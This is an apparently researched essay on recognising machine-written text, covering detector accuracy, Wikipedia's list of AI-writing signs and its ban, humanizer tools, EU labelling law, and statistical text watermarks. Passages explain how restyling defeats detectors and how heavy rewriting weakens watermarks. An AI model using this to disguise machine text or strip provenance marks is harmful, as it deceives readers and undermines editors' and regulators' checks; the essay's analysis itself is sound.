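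Detectors can also flag text that people wrote themselves and had a model polish. In the study by Saha and colleagues, about 3% of human reviews that a model had only polished were classified as fully machine-written. Karr and colleagues asked for somewhat freer rewriting, and Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results. These flags correctly indicate that a machine chose many of the words, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the author had nothing to say.

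General chat models have recently caught up with the specialised tools. In 2025, GPT-4o recognised only one of the 30 articles that o1-pro had written to avoid known tells, even with the readers' guide in its prompt. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on one text at a time, with a short prompt and no web access. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, though the result does little to favour its product. Claude Opus 5.5 could also tell which company's model had written a text, with 98% accuracy for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

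Text from current models is therefore still recognisable, at least in their default style, and casual readers no longer have to rely on their own judgement because they can use one of these models to check. The tests did not include a current model given detailed style instructions.

Restyling also makes a detector's flags less reliable, even if its error rate on human text stays the same. Suppose 50 of 1,000 students hand in machine-written essays, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the other 950, which is nine or ten essays. If it also flags 97% of the machine-written essays, about one flag in six is wrong. If restyling lowers that rate to 4%, the detector finds only two of the 50, and more than four flags in five are wrong.

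## Wikipedia's list of signs, and its use as an instruction

In 2023, some of Wikipedia's volunteer editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and repair text pasted in from chat models. According to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, the project began when a few editors noticed a lot of unnatural writing with clear signs that a machine had produced it. The volunteers describe these signs in the project's *Signs of AI writing*, probably the best-known list of its kind. In January 2026, a developer turned the list into instructions for Claude to avoid these signs in its own writing.

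### The list and its warnings

Wikipedia's editors build the list from passages in real articles, drafts and discussions, link to the edit that added each passage, and group the passages by the writing habit they show. One example, from a 2024 article, calls the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the list, in which the editors said they had observed the patterns over "many thousands of instances" of machine text.

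The editors also say the signs might matter because a model tends towards wording that would fit many subjects and can lose rare facts. For example, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" can turn into "a revolutionary titan of industry", which sounds grander but leaves out what the person did.

Some entries include dates. Models from around 2023 often added that something was "important to note". In 2024 and 2025, models with web search often wrote that details were not widely documented when they had failed to find them. Since about July 2026, models have tended to warn that a claim should be treated as one thing "rather than" another. According to the editors, this habit was almost unheard of before then, so it is poor evidence that a model wrote an older edit.

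Other entries are less reliable. One says that the newest models are hard-coded never to use em dashes, but an editor has marked part of that passage as needing a citation. The list also cites Graphite's study for the claim that machine text is not becoming more like human writing. Graphite found this for GPT-6 Astra but not for Claude Opus 5.5.

The list is advice, not Wikipedia policy, and it repeatedly warns against treating a sign as proof. Many of the same habits occur in editorials, blogs and fan fiction. Italian schools often teach pupils not to repeat words, so an Italian editor may vary terms as older models did. The project's own manual, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, tells even heavy users of language models not to trust their impressions too much, although research suggests that such users are right about 90% of the time.

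That figure still leaves room for many false alarms when most articles are human-written, as is also true of detectors. If 5% of new articles are machine-written and such an editor also wrongly suspects 3% of the human-written ones, nearly two in five suspicions will be wrong.

### Speedy deletion and the ban

In August 2025, the English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule for the speedy deletion of machine-written pages. Speedy deletion lets an administrator remove a page without the usual discussion, which can take a week. One reviewer of new articles had complained of a non-stop flood of "horrendous drafts".

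The rule, known as G15, requires clear evidence, such as a leftover chatbot phrase like "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Neither a high score from an AI-text detector nor a word like "pivotal" is enough. In a December 2025 copy of Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, the rule's title referred to pages "without human review". The title now refers to "unambiguously" machine-generated pages, which puts the emphasis on where the text came from.

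In March 2026, the editors went further and prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text. Editors may still have a model copy-edit their own writing or help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. An editor called Chaotic Enby proposed the rule with help from the cleanup project, according to Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026), in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper. Because of these exceptions, an article can contain real signs of machine writing without breaking the rule.

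One reason for keeping models out of articles is that they make things up. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales told AFP in June that newer models did so less often, but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). The headline of IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) gives another reason, to protect a "purely human-written corpus". That reason would apply even to a flawless machine-written article, so disguising one would still hide a broken rule.

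### Humanizer

Humanizer is a file of instructions, called a "skill", that Claude Code reads when a task calls for it. The developer Siqi Chen based it on Wikipedia's list and describes its purpose as removing signs of AI-generated text so that writing sounds "natural and human". The software directory ecosyste.ms dates the project to 18 January 2026. Another program, Hermes Agent, later included a version by default.

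Wikipedia's editors call their list "descriptive" and stress that it contains observations, not rules. Chen's file turns the observations into rules for any text a user supplies, although the editors warn that some of the signs may mean little outside Wikipedia. The file also needs updating as new models produce different signs. By October 2026, disclaimers about sources were one of the most common signs in new machine text on Wikipedia, including "rather than" warnings that hardly existed when Humanizer appeared.

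Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) describes a small test in which the reporter asked Claude for about 50 words on any non-fiction topic and got a vague passage about artificial intelligence "reshaping industries worldwide". Humanizer rewrote it and listed its changes, which included more concrete wording and the replacement of em dashes, although it had not replaced them. The reporter thought the result still sounded unnatural, and GPTZero rated it 100% AI-written. One short passage is weak evidence about the tool in general, but it illustrates a problem with any such rewrite. The original contained almost no facts, so there was little for the rewrite to make more concrete.

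Wikipedia's editors do not appear to have responded to Humanizer publicly. In December 2025, a month before Humanizer existed, their list already included a request that people cleaning up articles not treat the signs as the problems to be fixed, because "that could just make detection harder". The same reasoning applies to a tool that removes the signs automatically.

### Does removing the signs wrong the reader?

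*Stylistic masking* means changing the style of machine-written text so that readers do not recognise its origin. The best argument against it comes from how Wikipedia's editors use their list. They treat a sign as a reason to look for more serious problems, so it is useful even though it is not proof.

Suppose an editor has time to check the sources of 20 out of 200 new articles. Twenty of the 200 contain false citations. Fifteen of those sound machine-written, as do 5 of the articles without false citations. By checking the 20 that sound machine-written, the editor finds 15 of the articles with false citations. If the writers have removed the signs of machine writing, the editor has to choose at random and finds only two on average.

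A different objection arose in July 2026, when scientists argued over a humanizer for papers and grant applications released by Jie Ding, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Minnesota. 李 (2026) collected the reactions in a Chinese news report, *“人性化”工具可消除AI生成文本的痕迹，引发科学家警惕*. The plant biologist Miguel Angel Blazquez called the tool deceptive, and the information scientist Cassidy Sugimoto feared that its use would harm science. Michael Lauer, who long oversaw external grants at the US National Institutes of Health, said that using a humanizer to evade detection would be very serious misconduct. He considers trying to hide a violation worse than the violation itself. Because he objects to the intention to conceal, his objection would apply even to an excellent grant application.

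Misha Teplitskiy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, defended humanizers. Many scientists whose first language is not English use AI to polish their writing, and he argues that making the result sound natural helps them compete on equal terms. Otherwise, reviewers who dislike a machine-sounding style may mark down good research for its phrasing.

Ding argued in his defence that people should judge the tool separately from what its users do with it. If a journal requires authors to disclose AI assistance, failing to do so is misconduct however they produced the text. After the criticism, he changed the tool's description from removing common signs of AI to improving clarity and tone, though the new description doesn't change what the tool does. Consistent with his argument, he also added a note that using the tool does not release authors from their duty to disclose.

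Defenders of masking can also point out that the signs are largely accidents of training. OpenAI never intended the word "goblin" as a signal to readers. Cutting "pivotal" from a colleague's draft is not usually considered deception when a human editor does it, and the professional writers who edited the LAMP paragraphs removed thousands of such phrases.

Critics can reply that a human editor usually has to understand a sentence to improve it. Someone who objects to "a revolutionary titan of industry" may look up what the man did and restore the mention of the train coupling. An automatic rewrite can remove the phrase without anyone checking the facts, and readers may mistake the plain style for a sign that someone did.

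This reply shows that plain style has become weaker evidence of care, but not that masking is always wrong. Developers also remove signs of machine writing in training, and using a newer model that produces fewer of them does not in itself deceive readers. Readers therefore have no general right to these accidental signs. They have a much better complaint when someone removes the signs to get around a rule or to make them believe that a person wrote the text. A rewrite that is harmless in a thank-you email can be deceptive in a Wikipedia article. Ding's position is compatible with this. The critics still worry that humanizers will tempt more scientists to hide their use of AI, but neither side offered figures on whether this happens.

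### Accusations over a dash

Taking the signs as proof can also harm people who wrote their own text. On 17 May 2026, Nike congratulated the tennis player Jannik Sinner in a post on X that ended "This isn't just history — it's his story in the making." A viral post accused the company of a "GPT AI-ism", according to Creative Bloq's *How the em dash got caught in the crossfire*, and many other users joined in. MediaPost's *The AI Accusation Era Is Here, And Brands Aren't Ready* argues that they condemned the caption for its dash, not for bad writing.

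The caption also uses the "not just X" pattern, so the accusers could have pointed to two signs. But advertisers like dramatic contrasts whether or not they use a chat model. Drucker (2026) reports the accusations in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* but gives no evidence of how Nike wrote the post.

A dash would be weak evidence even if models used more of them than people do. Suppose a third of company posts are machine-written, and a dash appears in 20% of the machine-written posts and 10% of the rest. A post with a dash then has a 50% chance of being machine-written, up from 33%. If models use dashes less often than people, a dash makes machine authorship less likely. This may already have been true in May, since GPT-5.4 used fewer dashes in Freeburg's tests than the published essays contained on average.

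Mustafa Ocal, a computer scientist who studies how to detect machine text, told Drucker that he agrees with writers who complain that they have always used em dashes and that AI copied the habit from them. One of his colleagues refuses to give up the dash just because AI exists. Others may decide that it is safer to avoid it, and a false belief about machine text would then change how they write.

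Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on English-language web pages for the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* In July 2026, it found significant signs of AI in 10% of a random sample, and in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. It flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, which is a rough estimate of its false alarm rate.

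The researchers also counted several familiar features in pages published after ChatGPT's release. The figures are six-month averages per 10,000 words.

| Feature | January 2023 | July 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.79 | 4.20 | 11.19 |
| Commas before the last item in a list | 34.04 | 42.57 | 55.51 |
| Words associated with AI | 11.94 | 21.42 | 26.02 |
| "Not just X, it's Y" | 0.87 | 1.88 | 2.36 |

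Pew reports that use of the words more than doubled and use of the "not just" pattern nearly tripled. Most of that growth came between the first two columns. From July 2023 to January 2026, the words rose by only about 21% and the pattern by about 26%. The first column covers only pages published after 30 November 2022, so it is probably based on fewer pages and may be a poor starting point. The rise in em dashes is more convincing because it is even larger when measured from July 2023 than from the first column.

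These counts don't show who wrote a particular page. The list of words includes "key", "essential" and "significant", which people often use, and some of the increase may come from people who picked up the style from machines. Bestvater and colleagues say that a dash alone doesn't mean someone used AI, and that the patterns emerge only across many documents.

Unlike the people on X who accused Nike, Wikipedia's volunteers have a procedure for individual cases. They advise one another to talk to a suspected editor first, ask if they are unsure, and take difficult cases to a public noticeboard, according to the Taiwanese news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026).

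### Checking sources without the signs

For some faults, removing the sign also fixes the problem. An editor who deletes the claim that a statistical institute marked "a pivotal moment" improves the article, because the claim was empty. But changing the style does not correct an invented fact or a false citation.

Earlier versions of Wikipedia's list differ on how often deeper problems remain in polished text. The editors wrote in the December 2025 copy that these problems "can be" present, and in the version quoted in beSpacific's *Signs of AI writing* that they "likely will" be. Neither passage gives a figure.

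In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students write for Wikipedia, describes running the AI detector Pangram on all 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT was released. Wiki Education did not object to the use of AI as long as the content was accurate, so about half its staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles. They often found that the cited sources did not support the text.

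Without the flags, the staff would have had to check a random sample or all 3,078 articles. At the same pace, checking all of them would have taken about 17 months. Masking could therefore give editors much more work even if it added no errors to Wikipedia, because they would no longer know which articles to check first.

The article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* shows how little style can reveal about sources. 林 reports that it once contained machine-written paragraphs citing real German and French publications that were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the cleanup project, said in October 2026 that models may find a real source and then misdescribe it. Volunteers therefore now check whether the sources support the claims, as well as looking for stock phrases. One volunteer has built a tool to help, but it also makes mistakes.

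Editors still have some evidence that doesn't depend on style, such as the first version of an article and the author's other recent edits. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's software has looked for citations that may have come from a chatbot, and it warns users who paste in text that contains a chatbot's metadata. Editors can also ask authors to explain their choices. Tech Brew mentions the ability to do this as one of the best signs of human writing on Wikipedia's list. These checks take longer than noticing the word "pivotal", and someone still has to find the French publication and read enough of it to see that it is about the wrong animal.

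## What disclosure rules require

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires some machine-made text to carry a mark or label, whatever its style. No law requires anyone to keep machine-sounding words such as "pivotal" in a text so that readers can guess where it came from.

### Who must mark and who must label

Article 50 gives separate duties to providers and deployers of AI systems. A *provider* develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must mark generated text in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it. A *deployer* uses an AI system professionally, as a newspaper or a hotel might. Deployers must tell readers when certain published texts are machine-made.

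Private use, such as writing wedding vows with a chat model, is exempt. The European Commission's Q&A *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the exemption ends once someone regularly earns money from the activity, so a freelance copywriter who uses one is a deployer.

The labelling duty covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what this means. "Published" means open to a fairly large number of unrelated readers, so private letters and company intranets don't count. "Public interest" is broad and includes politics, public health, consumer safety and any economic or scientific development that people might debate. A weather service's storm warning and an AI summary of a newspaper article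 about a town council both count, but a fantasy novel doesn't.

Deployers can leave out the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which means at least checking the facts, not just correcting the spelling.

A text can lose this exemption if a model restyles it after the editor has approved it. The European Commission treats the reformulated text as AI-generated, and any substantive change voids the exemption. An editor who puts an approved article through a humanizer may therefore have to review it again. Restyling first and checking the facts last is simpler, and would also catch any errors that the restyling introduced.

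Providers are also exempt from marking text when the system only performs standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. Grammar correction and minor polishing qualify, but it is unclear whether a complete change of style does. Under the guidelines, editing is more than standard if a material change affects "meaning, style or intent", so a change of style alone could be enough. But in their example of a rewrite that needs marking, "style, structure and meaning" all change. A provider may or may not have to mark a report if its model replaces every cliché but keeps the meaning.

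The labelling duty and, for new systems, the marking duty have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the Act, gave providers of systems already on the EU market until 2 December 2026 to start marking (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Text generated before August needs no label. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

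Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which was published in June. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed the part for providers. Signing does not prove that a company obeys the law, but companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance another way and may face more questions from regulators.

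### A blog post and a news article

Suppose an employee of a furniture company writes a blog post about its new chairs, a chat model rewrites it in a livelier style, and the company publishes it. The company is the deployer, and the employee has no separate duty. If the post only describes the chairs, it needs no label, because the guidelines exclude advertisements and product descriptions that make no claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability.

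If the post also claims that the wood is sustainable or the foam resists fire, it may count as informing the public on a matter of public interest. The company would then need either a label or a proper review by someone who can check those claims. In *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg likewise advises companies to look more closely at reports and commentary that touch on consumer safety, public health or the economy.

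Suppose a local news site publishes a machine-written article about the safety of the town's drinking water, and nobody checks it. The site has to label the article. Under the code, the label must clearly show the letters "AI", for example near the headline or at the top of the text. The site still has to label the article if it tells the model to write like a seasoned reporter. The same is true if a second model edits the article and a person then glances over the grammar, which the guidelines list as an example of inadequate review.

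The same article could appear unchanged without a label if a knowledgeable editor had checked it and the publisher had taken responsibility for it. Under the law, the absence of a label therefore doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the article. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, contrasts such an article with an email that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, which can still carry a hidden mark.

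### China and California

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, are stricter about text. Services that write or converse like a person must generally show a visible notice in or beside the text, and providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. People who publish generated content online must declare it. The rules have no general exemption for text that an editor has reviewed. A provider may leave out the visible notice at a user's request, but the user then takes on the duty to label.

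The United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI-generated content, according to CEPA, a think tank. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to mark images, video and audio, but not text. The act would therefore not require a visible notice on the unreviewed article about drinking water, though China and the EU would.

### How a text watermark works

Plain text has no place for the signed record of origin that an image file can carry, so providers have to hide a mark in the choice of words. A *statistical watermark* is a pattern in those choices that only software can recognise. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) explains that the method works because a model often has several plausible choices for the next token.

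A simple version works like this:

1. Before the model chooses a token, a program combines the last few tokens with a secret key. It uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, in a way that looks random.
2. The program makes the green tokens slightly more likely, and the model chooses.
3. The program makes a new division for the next token, and so on through the text.
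4. To check a text later, a detector with the same key reconstructs every division and counts the green tokens.

In text without the watermark, about half the tokens will be green by chance. For a text of *n* tokens, of which *g* are green, the detector can calculate how far the count is above that level:

z = (*g* − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n*/2)

If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 4.2, and chance would produce a count that high in fewer than one text in 10,000. If 26 of 40 tokens are green, the share is also 65%, but z is only 1.9, and chance would produce a count that high in about one text in 25. Short texts are therefore hard to judge. The code requires a watermark in plain text of more than 200 tokens, but allows for lower reliability there than in very long texts.

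According to IT-Online, Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. SynthID-Text has candidate tokens compete in rounds instead of dividing the vocabulary in two, but it also leaves a pattern that a detector can find with the key. It adds no hidden characters.

The watermark doesn't depend on a recognisable style, because the same word may be green after one phrase and red after another. If a user bans "tapestry", the watermark still favours the green words among those that remain. Watermarked text can therefore avoid every known sign of machine style and still contain a detectable pattern. The pattern is weaker where the model has little choice of words, as in a quotation or a list of names.

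Heavy rewriting weakens the watermark because the new words are chosen without the key. Suppose someone replaces 70% of the tokens in the 200-token text. About half of the replacements are green, so the green share falls from 65% to about 54.5%, or 109 tokens. About one in nine unwatermarked texts of that length would have at least that many green tokens by chance. The actual drop would be larger, because changing one token also changes which tokens count as green after it. In a 2,000-token text, a green share of 54.5% would still be strong evidence of the watermark.

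Both companies acknowledge these limits. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI found in its own tests that editing can weaken its watermark. Anthropic has warned that its mark may be undetectable in text that is very short, heavily rewritten or mixed with other writing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). It has also warned that the mark can appear in human writing that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. A positive result is therefore evidence that Claude processed the text, but it is little evidence of who had the ideas.

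In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises to mark the output of every Claude model launched in the EU from 2 August 2026, wherever people use the model. OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark ChatGPT's text in the EU and let API developers opt in. Its watermark will also cover code, according to *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026), although the Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty.

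Ordinary readers may not be able to check for these marks. Because text watermarks are less reliable than other marks, the code lets companies restrict the detector to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, until better methods exist. This lowers the risk that a teacher will treat a weak result as proof, but a reader who suspects that AI wrote an email can still judge only by its style.

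The code prohibits signatories from offering or promoting tools whose purpose is to get around the machine-readable marks. Asking for shorter sentences does not have that purpose, even if a thorough rewrite in another program happens to weaken the watermark.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

Asking a model for plainer prose is different from asking it to lie about what it is. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, lets a business give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has a general rule against misleading users. A user can waive this rule, for instance to play a game in which the model pretends to be human, but a developer cannot.

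Disclosure rules concern what a model tells the person it is talking to. When a user asks for a cover letter that begins "I have worked in kitchens for twelve years", the model drafts the user's statement and makes no claim about itself.

The companies also have rules about what users do with the text. OpenAI's terms of use forbid users to represent output as human-generated. A student who submits output with a signed declaration that no AI was involved clearly breaks that rule. It is less clear whether the rule applies to someone who sends a restyled email without mentioning how it was written. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits deceptive content such as fake reviews, and requires businesses to tell customers when they are talking to an AI system. Both companies have written bans on em dashes or stock phrases into their own products, and neither treats such a ban as deception in itself.

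### What disclosure does to trust

People have a reason to hide their use of AI even when they have done nothing wrong. In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who did not. The effect remained when the disclosure was worded differently and when it was mandatory. It was smaller among people with a favourable view of technology, but did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to a sense that using AI for the task was not quite legitimate.

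Being exposed by someone else reduced trust more than disclosing did. Whether a writer keeps more trust by hiding AI use therefore depends on the chance of being found out. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in a writer by 10 points on some scale and exposure lowers it by 15. Hiding then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 10 ÷ 15, or about 67%. Casual readers seldom recognise machine text, so the actual chance is often much lower. This calculation leaves out the reader's interest in knowing and any legal penalty.

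Labels also affect how people judge the text. In two experiments with almost 5,000 people in the US and the UK, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that participants judged headlines less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. Participants tended to assume that "AI-generated" meant a machine had written the whole article without supervision.

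The EU's rules may reinforce that assumption. According to the code, the label is meant to show readers where a text came from, not whether they can trust it. But publishers can omit the label after a proper review, so labelled articles will mostly be ones that nobody has properly checked, and readers would have good reason to distrust them. The code provides separate icons for "generated" and "modified" content, and people in user tests found icons with such words clearer. Clearer icons might help a writer who used a model only to rework a draft, though it is unknown whether they would reduce the loss of trust.

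### Making a model sound less human

Some researchers instead use style instructions to stop a model from sounding like a person. Miller (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, argues that a programming assistant that talks like a colleague encourages people to trust its work without checking it. "I've fixed the bug" implies that someone has confirmed the repair, while "Applied patch to line 42" prompts the reader to check the change.

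Miller wrote a system prompt with seven rules, which he calls a *voice model*. The prompt says that the model has no identity or feelings, and bans the first person, emotional words, vague hedging, expressions of preference, references to earlier conversation, chatty openings and pleasantries. He tested it on Claude Sonnet 4 with 30 programming tasks, running each one 13 times with the prompt and 13 times with no system prompt. A program searched the answers for 82 patterns that suggest a human speaker.

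| Type of pattern | No system prompt | Seven rules |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 735 | 1 |
| Chatty framing | 178 | 2 |
| Emotional words | 119 | 0 |
| Hedging | 116 | 23 |
| Pleasantries | 78 | 0 |
| References to earlier conversation | 4 | 6 |
| Preferences | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 1,233 | 33 |

The total fell by 97%. Shorter answers explain part of the drop, since the average length fell from 528 words to 267, but the rate per word still fell by about 95%. Many of the remaining hits were false alarms, such as "could be shorter" in a remark about code. The instruction was far more effective than GPT-4.1's ban on em dashes, perhaps because programming answers rarely need the word "I".

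The experiment shows that Claude followed the rules, but not that its answers were better. Miller did not check whether the shorter answers had lost useful explanations, or whether programmers found more errors when reading them. The comparison also can't be used to tell which part of the prompt mattered, because the other answers had no system prompt. A simple request to be brief and impersonal might have done nearly as well.

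What sounds human varies from reader to reader. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, asked 350 people to highlight the human-like parts of chatbot answers and rewrite them to sound less human. Two people judged each of the 700 answers, and at least one of them found human-like behaviour in about 80% of the answers. Participants most often noticed apparent feelings or opinions (46%) and social skills (42%). The researchers used the rewrites to build a list of possible changes, such as removing "I" or stating that the system is not human. They also reviewed earlier work and found that only 5 of the 11 papers that proposed changes to a system's output had tested whether those changes made it seem less human.

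Making text sound less human is also different from making it sound machine-written. Removing a cheerful "Happy to help!" makes text sound both less human and less machine-written, because the phrase suggests a person with feelings but many readers recognise it as a chatbot's. Removing "I" makes a programming assistant seem less like a colleague, but it may make a personal essay seem more machine-written.

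Article 50 also requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A mechanical tone is no substitute for disclosure, because a customer could easily take "Refund issued. Allow five days." for a message from a busy human clerk.
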